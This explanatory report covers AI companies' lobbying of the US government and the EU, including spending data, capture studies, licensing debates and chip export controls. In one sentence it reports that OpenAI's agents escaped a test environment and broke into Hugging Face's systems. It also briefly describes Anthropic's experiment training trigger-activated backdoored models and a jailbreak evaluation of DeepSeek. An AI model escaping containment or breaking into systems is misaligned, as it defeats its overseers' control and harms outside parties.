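Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists must report on the lobbyists' federal work every quarter, and anyone can read the reports online. These reports are the most regular public record of AI developers' dealings with the American government, but they contain much less information than the private letters and drafts that historians of the older industries could eventually read. Researchers have tried to learn more by interviewing experts, reading news coverage and analysing the comments that companies send to agencies.

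### What a lobbying report contains

Each quarter, a company estimates what it spent on federal lobbying, picks general subjects from a list of codes and describes the specific issues in its own words. It also lists its lobbyists and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The issue descriptions can be very brief. In its U.S. Senate *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI described its lobbying under the computer-industry code as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

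The company does not have to state whether it supported or opposed a bill, which clauses it wanted to change, or how it divided the money among subjects, and it does not report results. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) pointed out that a declared expense does not show that a proposal passed or that the company received favourable treatment.

Political donations and lobbying of state governments appear in other records, although ProPublica warns that some organisations include state lobbying in their federal totals. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register. Public comments to an agency and written answers to an official's request for specific information do not count as lobbying contacts. The exclusion for written answers could matter for AI, because officials often need technical help from developers, who can give it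 in writing without reporting a contact.

Some organised efforts to influence policy also fall outside the law's definition of lobbying. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI policy, and Axios reported that the group did not plan to lobby.

### Spending since 2023

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. It compares single quarters because published yearly totals use different counting methods. A dash means the source reports give no figure for that quarter.

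| Company | Jul–Sep 2023 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 | – |
| Google | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | at least 2 | 2.69 | at least 2 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | – | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | 1.25 or 1.40 | 2.15 |

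Anthropic's figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from its own filings, as listed by Legilist. Most of the others come from Axios's quarterly tallies of the filings: one for 2023, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Legis1 gives OpenAI's figure for 2025, and UA.News's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* gives Microsoft's minimum. OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023, according to a Financial Times count cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025).

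Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in early 2025 to $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.53 million over the same period. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta still spent three times as much as Anthropic and five times as much as OpenAI. But Meta's lobbyists also worked on online child safety, privacy and energy, so the totals cannot be used to rank the companies by how hard they lobbied on AI.

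The lobbying filings of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI for the third quarter of 2026 add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the three companies' spending at about $7.5 million. The news site Infobae attributed the difference to accounting methods. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their spending under the lobbying law's definition, while Nvidia used the tax code's, which also includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public. Nvidia's figure is therefore not strictly comparable with the other two, but this cannot explain the gap, because the three filed totals add up to $5.79 million whichever method each company used.

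POGO may also have counted the fees that outside lobbying firms reported receiving from the three companies. A company's own total should already include those fees, so adding the amounts from the firms' separate reports would count the same money twice. Infobae's figures for Nvidia suggest that they also include such fees. Infobae put the company's spending for the first nine months of 2026 at $6.04 million, which implies about $2.5 million in the first quarter, but according to UA.News, Nvidia's quarterly spending first passed $2 million in the third quarter. The double-counting explanation is an inference from the arithmetic.

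A change in how lobbying spending is counted can also look like a change in the spending itself. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spent $1.8 million in the first half of that year. A year later it reported that OpenAI had nearly doubled its first-half spending to $2.22 million, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that relayed the report. The later report implies that OpenAI spent a little over $1.1 million in the first half of 2025. If it spent $1.8 million, as first reported, the increase was less than a quarter.

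Other counts cover AI lobbying across the whole economy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. For *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They counted 1,332 lobbyists in 2022 (11 per cent of all federal lobbyists) and 3,570 in 2025 (26 per cent). Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the 2025 total, counting each lobbyist once per client.

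This count includes every lobbyist who mentioned AI at least once in a year, so a hospital's lobbyist who raised it once counts as much as someone who works on nothing else. The search also misses lobbying that a client described vaguely, for example as "energy infrastructure". Tanglis and O'Grady say the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data show that lobbying grew while Congress passed little regulation, but the same could have happened if divisions unrelated to lobbying had kept Congress from acting. The threat of regulation can also cause companies to hire lobbyists.

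### What OpenAI and Anthropic declared

In its early years in Washington, OpenAI lobbied on particular bills. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four of them, including one against deceptive AI-generated material in elections and one to give researchers access to public computing resources. By the first half of 2026, the company was reporting broad subjects such as copyright, cybersecurity, privacy, and cloud computing and infrastructure.

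OpenAI's report for the third quarter of 2026 was more specific, listing cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Its lobbyists contacted Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State Departments and the Small Business Administration. During that quarter, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company therefore had an obvious reason to discuss cybersecurity evaluations, but the entry does not show whether it wanted stricter or looser ones.

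Anthropic's lists of lobbying subjects are longer and reflect its disputes with the government. Early in 2026, when the company was fighting the Pentagon over permitted uses of its models, Axios found that its subjects included "acceptable use policy", supply chain risk and defence procurement. In the second quarter it reported lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, AI in health care and funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Axios reported that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic in June and that the company took its models offline while it negotiated.

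In the third quarter, Anthropic lobbied on the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act and a presidential order renaming AI "superintelligence". Its lobbying report also lists the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data-centre developers pay their centres' electricity costs, but does not include Anthropic's position on that bill.

Some of the increase in spending may therefore be a response to government action against the companies themselves. A company can contest a decision about its own model without trying to shape the rules for everyone, although its lobbyists can do both in the same meeting.

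Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees a stronger effect. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, she told the Financial Times that Washington relies on mild, unenforceable measures because of the industry's lobbying offensive. She may be right, but she gave no measure of the effect, and she also said the industry had resoundingly lost its fight in Congress over state AI laws.

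### Expert interviews and news coverage

Before most of this spending, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, or direct attempts to persuade officials. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned the management of information, seven mentioned the industry's social status, and seven mentioned its influence on the media.

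The experts worried most about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. The first two worries match what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, so the experts seem to have been less concerned about rules designed to exclude competitors.

These numbers measure expert opinion. If 15 of 17 experts name agenda-setting, it is worth investigating, but their answers do not show how often companies attempt it or whether it works.

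Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage for attempts at influence. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss reports about AI regulation. The researchers used these discussions and earlier literature to list 27 "capture mechanisms", from lobbying and political contributions to retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerated claims about technology. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, of which 25 were drawn at random from a larger set the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025.

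Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label that either of them thought lacked sufficient evidence. This left 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The discussions corrected simple mistakes and clarified definitions, but because the two labellers agreed so little at first, another team might well have reached a different total.

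Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the experts collected but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Neither figure is a good measure of how common lobbying is. The experts deliberately collected articles about capture, and routine meetings between lobbyists and officials rarely make the news.

The study's idea of a capture mechanism is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's test. Apart from arguments and publicity, the largest category was "elusion of law", which includes breaches of copyright, privacy and labour law. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without changing any rule or winning over any official. The list also includes governments adopting the industry's arguments, which officials might do because they find them convincing. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they state that they did not try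 to measure how far it occurs, so their list is more useful as a guide to what to investigate than as a measure of influence.

### Movement of staff between government and companies

The same 100 articles contained ten cases of the "revolving door", in which people move between public office and the companies affected by their decisions. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Four of the ten, two in the United States and two in Britain, involved officials who held a stake in a company while in office. Birhane and colleagues give Cédric O as an example of the revolving door. He is a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to the AI developer Mistral and a shareholder in it. The ten cases are weak evidence of how common such moves are, because they include only those that reached the news.

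American lobbying records are a better source for counting former officials who lobby on AI. Lobbyists must name any senior government or congressional post they held in the twenty years before they began working for a client on the registration form published by the Clerk of the House of Representatives. However, Public Citizen's headline totals do not separate former officials from other AI lobbyists.

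Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper, who has lobbied for OpenAI, was once senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich. ProPublica's record of Samp's work for OpenAI lists four bills, including the one on public computing resources, which Heinrich sponsored. These facts do not show what OpenAI wanted from the bill or whether Samp discussed it with Heinrich.

Other moves don't appear in lobbying filings, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out. Rich Glick once chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity markets. His consulting firm now represents the Data Center Coalition in policy discussions at PJM, which operates the electricity market for all or part of 13 states. The coalition's members include OpenAI and Anthropic.

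A company may hire a former official for their knowledge or for their contacts. An official who hopes for such a job might also favour the company while still in office, which would be much closer to capture. To show this, a researcher would have to examine the decisions the official made before leaving office, which neither the news study nor the registration forms cover.

### Evidence in public comments

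Agencies publish most of the comments they receive on proposed rules, so researchers can read what companies wrote. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026, used these comments to look for information capture, Wagner's term for control through sheer volume of information. The study began with 13,698 comments submitted in response to 40 calls for comment on AI by ten federal agencies. The researchers removed submissions shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. After checking a language model's accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand, they used it to extract the sources that each comment cited.

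Businesses submitted 709 of these comments, more than any other group, but cited less evidence than other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

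Trade associations complicate this result because they cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The researchers suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, a company's own comment understates the evidence submitted on its behalf.

The researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own work, though they had also expected businesses to do so unusually often. Thirty-eight organisations made 55 per cent of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, made up 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations and 38.5 per cent of universities'.

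The number of citations is an imperfect test of Wagner's theory, because a long technical argument without citations can take an agency's staff just as long to read and answer. The business category also covers companies of every kind, so the average might not reflect how a few frontier developers behave. Comments are only the public part of the process, and a company that submits one with little detail may have made its detailed case in private meetings.

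The study also does not measure what the comments achieved, since many of the proposals had not led to regulation. Research on other federal rules has tried to measure this, with mixed results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But it also cites Alexander Love's analysis of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Comparing requests with outcomes comes closer to testing for capture than counting lobbyists or citations does, but it does not show why an agency agreed to a change.

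In a 2025 paper on "AI safety" and regulatory oversight, Yew and Judge argue that companies' technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Suppose an agency is considering a rule that would let outside inspectors test new models. A developer offers to publish its own test results instead, and correctly points out that its tests are more advanced than any the agency has. If the agency accepts, the public may get good tests for a while, but the developer decides what to measure and can stop whenever it likes.

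The developer in this example could be entirely sincere about safety, like the Baptists in Yandle's theory. The argument therefore describes how capture could happen. Showing that it did happen would require evidence that the company's offer led officials to drop a binding duty they had intended to impose.

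## Requests that would exclude rivals: licences for large models and bans on Chinese ones

In May 2023 the head of OpenAI asked Congress to require a licence for the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told the Senat that requiring government approval for new models would be disastrous. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for measures against Chinese developers. Licences and measures against Chinese developers could each have kept competitors out of the market, which Stigler expected an industry to seek. But each also had a serious safety or security argument for it, and some supporters had no commercial stake.

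### What Altman proposed in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after his company released ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they could. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed that a model pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and that independent experts check the developer's compliance.

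When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should set the threshold for requiring a licence, Altman said the easiest measure was training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. He would have preferred to license models with particular abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Under his proposal, start-ups, researchers and open-source developers would have a different framework. He told another senator that he wanted the licence for future systems approaching human-level general intelligence, not for the models of 2023. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) asked more loosely for "licensing or registration requirements".

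OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking for regulation of his own company. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few firms able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent government body.

Others at the hearing shared Altman's support for licensing. Senator Lindsey Graham argued for an agency that could put a developer out of business by revoking its licence. Gary Marcus, a scientist, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, and told the senators that the big companies' plan amounted to "trust us". The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and three Democratic senators among the supporters of a federal AI agency. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, resisted a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, though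 she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

### "Frontier AI Regulation"

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described how licensing might work. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came mainly from universities and think tanks. According to a note on the first page, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim.

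Licensing was the strictest of several options in the paper, which also included voluntary certification and a regulator with the power to fine. A developer might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. It might also need a licence to begin training, which would require showing that it could protect the model from theft. The argument for this earlier licence was that a model can do harm before its release if someone steals it or the developer uses it internally. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They said it might be excessive for the systems of the time.

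They also cited two opinion polls in which 52 and 70 per cent of Americans favoured requiring official approval for some AI systems. This is some evidence that licensing had a public purpose, although a poll question cannot convey what a licence would cost or whom it would exclude.

The paper lists regulatory capture among the risks of its own proposals. It warns that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that a regulator without enough expertise might come to depend on them. It suggests subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated. These passages make it harder to read the paper as a disguised request for protection. But they did not commit its authors' employers to anything, and a legislature could have adopted licensing without the safeguards.

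### Objections from open-model developers

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had given the authors feedback on their ideas. The same month, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that their approach might make society less safe. He wrote that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. A developer could therefore comply only by keeping the model to itself and selling access to a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The few people with the full model would then have far more power than everyone else. A licensing board that decided who could build such models would also be an exceptionally valuable target for regulatory capture.

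Howard also thought that the controls would fail, because thieves can copy a model like any other file and volunteers might pool their gaming computers to train a new one. He wanted governments to regulate dangerous uses instead. His prediction that the controls would fail is in some tension with his warning about concentrated power, because a licence that is easy to evade does little to keep rivals out.

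Other critics accused the large developers of acting in bad faith. Chris Padilla, who ran IBM's government affairs team, told Fortune in December 2023 that raising fears about open-source innovation was "sort of a classic regulatory capture approach". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that regulating open-source AI would leave a handful of American and Chinese companies in control. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), the researcher Andrew Ng urged governments not to pass rules that stifled open-source AI. According to the Press Herald, he also regretted not pushing back harder against fears of human extinction, which he thought gave governments an excuse to regulate.

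Most of these critics had commercial interests of their own. The Decoder suggested that Meta wanted its open-weight Llama models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, like Google's Android for phones, which would let it sell services on top of them. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, sent President Biden a letter of concern signed by the heads of several AI companies, including Mistral.

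### Would a threshold have spared small firms?

Supporters of licensing replied that small developers would never need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They estimated that a training run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million in computing alone. Almost no start-up or university could have spent that much in 2023, so nearly all of them would have been exempt.

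This exemption addresses the complaint about paperwork better than the complaint about competition. A start-up would be exempt while it posed no threat to OpenAI, but would need a licence once it tried to build a model as good as OpenAI's. How much the licence hindered it would depend on the conditions attached and on how quickly the agency made decisions, and Altman specified neither.

The threshold also exempted open-weight models less fully than it appeared to. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that someone could download a model trained with less compute than the threshold and train it further until it exceeded the limit. They suggested "minimal requirements" for releasing open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. Meta trained its largest Llama model of 2024 with about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That model would not have needed a licence but would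 have faced these requirements, so Altman's assurance about open source would not have covered it under this version of the scheme.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms cross it, which was the problem Ball described. But training methods also become more efficient, by about 400 per cent a year (a factor of five) in Ball's estimate. At that rate, a year after a model was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer could match it with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and need no licence. He adds that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Ball would rather regulate frontier companies as a whole, including the models they use only internally.

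### The October 2023 order

Congress never created the licence. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

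The order required reports but gave no official the power to block a release. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of the general reporting threshold, so the requirement probably applied to no model then on the market. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz told the Press Herald that reporting would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He may be right in general, but a report costs little compared with a $100 million training run.

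The general threshold matched the figure in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and officials may well have taken it from there. Several of the paper's authors worked for companies that the order would cover. However, the paper gave the number only as an example, and the match does not show that any company asked for it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Altman's reversal

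On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate again, this time to the Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) described a largely friendly hearing about winning the AI race against China, at which he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI. The Washington Post reported that he called requiring government approval before release "disastrous".

OpenAI had more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023, so a barrier to entry should have been more useful to it. Its decision to abandon the licence proposal by then counts against the simplest form of the accusation, that it wanted the licence mainly to keep rivals out.

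It is not strong evidence, though. The new administration had no interest in licensing, so OpenAI had little to gain by continuing to ask for it and might have lost some goodwill. Its newest rival, DeepSeek, was in China, so an American licensing requirement would have slowed OpenAI without necessarily slowing DeepSeek. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have supported licensing in 2023 and opposed it in 2025, but so might a company that sincerely feared dangerous AI and came to fear Chinese AI more.

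Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the licensing proposal was not capture, whatever OpenAI's motives, because policy never shifted. The executive order was much milder than what Altman had asked for, and it lasted less than fifteen months. The episode is better evidence that a company can publicly ask for regulation without risking much when Congress is unlikely to pass it soon.

### OpenAI's request about Chinese models

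In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from R1, while OpenAI charged $60 per million for o1. Anyone could also download R1 and run it without paying DeepSeek.

On 13 March OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, which included overriding state AI laws. The company called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It proposed that the countries with the freest access to American AI chips should ban "PRC-produced" equipment and models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. After news reports that OpenAI wanted a ban on Chinese models, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company did not want to restrict people's use of models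 like DeepSeek's. She said it wanted to let more countries buy American chips, provided their data centres did not rely on risky Chinese technology.

OpenAI argued that DeepSeek was a security risk because Chinese law could oblige it to hand over its users' data, and the Chinese government could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. OpenAI compared the risk to that of using telecoms equipment from Huawei.

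The concern about data is strong for DeepSeek's own app, which stores users' conversations in China, but weak for a copy of R1 running on an American company's servers, because those conversations never reach DeepSeek. The concern about manipulation applies to downloaded copies too. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write insecure code when a prompt contained a particular trigger, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that such sabotage is possible but is not evidence that DeepSeek has attempted it.

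Better evidence came six months after OpenAI made its request. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These results justify caution, although the Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad and so has an interest in the comparison. They are evidence of weak safeguards, which an American open-weight model could also have, not of control by the Chinese state.

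A ban would have helped OpenAI in any country that adopted it by removing a much cheaper competitor. American restrictions have so far been narrower. Several states and federal agencies barred DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and in December a defence law excluded its products from Pentagon systems. None of these measures prevented private American companies from using the models.

### Anthropic, Nvidia and chip exports

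Anthropic's requests focused on chips. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, before either company lobbied much. In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the controls should be stricter. He reasoned that more computing power produces more capable models and that China could not yet make enough good chips of its own, so controls might determine whether it matched the United States in a technology with great military value. In March, Anthropic asked the White House to tighten the rules, including those on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

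Some evidence suggested that the controls were working. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Amodei also said that DeepSeek's model was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons, though he did not think the model was yet dangerous in practice.

Anthropic stood to gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, while Nvidia stood to lose sales to China, which were about $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue, in the year to January 2025. Nvidia also argued on security grounds that controls would push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips and that America would lose its influence over the technology. When Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall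 tales". Large-scale smuggling was real, however. In December federal prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips.

Policy moved in both directions:

- In April 2025 the government required a licence for H20 sales to China, which effectively stopped them.
- In May it withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world.
- In the summer it allowed H20 sales again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.
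- In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 per cent share.
- In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against H200 sales with case-by-case review.

Nvidia got much of what it wanted after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued the case to Trump in person. Policy shifted in favour of a company that had openly worked for the change, so this case comes closer to meeting the capture test than anything OpenAI or Anthropic requested. But the government also wanted the revenue, and some officials accepted the argument about Huawei on its merits. Whether the public lost depends on how much the chips help China's armed forces, which is disputed.

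In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was still lobbying on the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let Congress block such sales.

### Complaints about copied outputs

A developer can improve a model cheaply by training it on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anderljung and colleagues recount that in March 2023 Stanford researchers trained a Meta model on answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Later research suggested that the resulting model did not match the OpenAI model's abilities. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models.

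In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. A year later it accused DeepSeek, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China, of continuing to free-ride on American research. The same month Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1 per cent.

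These figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic presented the copying as a security problem because a distilled model may acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards. It also said that copying made Chinese developers look more independent of American technology than they were, and that this strengthened the case for chip controls. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to complain even if the copying posed no security risk. Nobody suggested that OpenAI was a threat to national security when Anthropic cut off its access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking the terms of service, which also forbid using Claude to build a competing product.

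### Telling security from profit

In Yandle's story the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people, but one company can play both roles. If a Chinese model is unsafe and also cheap, excluding it protects both the public and the company's prices. The company may sincerely believe the model is dangerous, and its executives may not know which motive matters more to them.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its gains. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI had also given up some revenue by blocking users in China in 2024. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared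 selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. One would not expect a company that cared only about profit to offend an investor and supplier, though Anthropic may have judged that weaker Chinese competition was worth more than Nvidia's goodwill.

The scope of a request can also suggest why a company made it. A company worried about data reaching China should accept a rule that lets people run Chinese models on American or allied servers, while one worried about missing safeguards should want the same tests for every open-weight model, including American ones and its own. In its March 2025 proposal, OpenAI singled out models by country of origin. That makes sense if the fear is sabotage ordered by the Chinese government, but it goes further than concerns about privacy and safeguards require. Earlier drafts of the proposal might show whether OpenAI considered a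 narrower rule and why it chose this one.

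## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

Drafts from every stage of the European Union's AI Act are public, so anyone can compare what companies asked for with what they got. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each adopted its own version, and the agreed law entered into force in August 2024. Journalists and campaigners have also used EU rules on access to documents to obtain some of the papers that companies sent to officials.

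The Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams. Systems for these uses need detailed documentation and human oversight. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are the kind that frontier developers build. Much of the developers' lobbying was about whether to add such rules and how strict to make them.

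### OpenAI's white paper of 2022

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials that they feared the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, which TIME later obtained through a freedom-of-information request. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) compared the white paper with the text Parliament approved in June 2023.

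One amendment discussed in 2022 would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI wanted officials to scrap it and rely on a separate duty to label AI-generated content. Parliament left the amendment out and also dropped earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk.

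OpenAI had also asked for exceptions in education and employment, for uses such as drafting exam questions that a person would check. Legislators later added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, told TIME that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

The results closely match OpenAI's requests, but Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar things, so this does not show that OpenAI's paper was decisive. OpenAI said it wrote the paper because policymakers asked it to. The exemption is also defensible on its merits, since a tool that drafts exam questions is less dangerous than one that decides who passes.

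Parliament still regulated general-purpose models, through a new category of "foundation models" whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. A spokesperson said OpenAI had supported the new category. As with the American tobacco law, whether the change favoured developers depends on the starting point. The rules were more lenient than the strictest drafts of 2022 but stricter than the 2021 proposal, which contained no specific requirements for them.

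### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

By mid-November 2023 Spain, which was leading the negotiations for the member governments, had proposed a compromise. According to Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, the compromise would have applied basic transparency duties to all foundation models and stricter ones to those in use at scale. France, Germany and Italy objected. They had opposed any regulation of foundation models so firmly at a meeting on 9 November that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended it two hours early. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed the three countries' "sudden U-turn" to pressure from national AI companies, naming France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

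Aleph Alpha and Mistral both had ready access to senior officials. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded. Mistral's adviser Cédric O helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies criticized the Act, though as France's digital minister in 2022 he had said that "we need more regulation". After a dinner with President Macron, the founder of another French start-up wrote that the state had made an announcement based on what he had said a week earlier.

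Aleph Alpha argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the models. Italy, France and Germany took the same position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Negotiators reached a deal that December after 36 hours of talks.

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | The three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
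| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Risk assessment, documentation, summary of copyrighted training data | A "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
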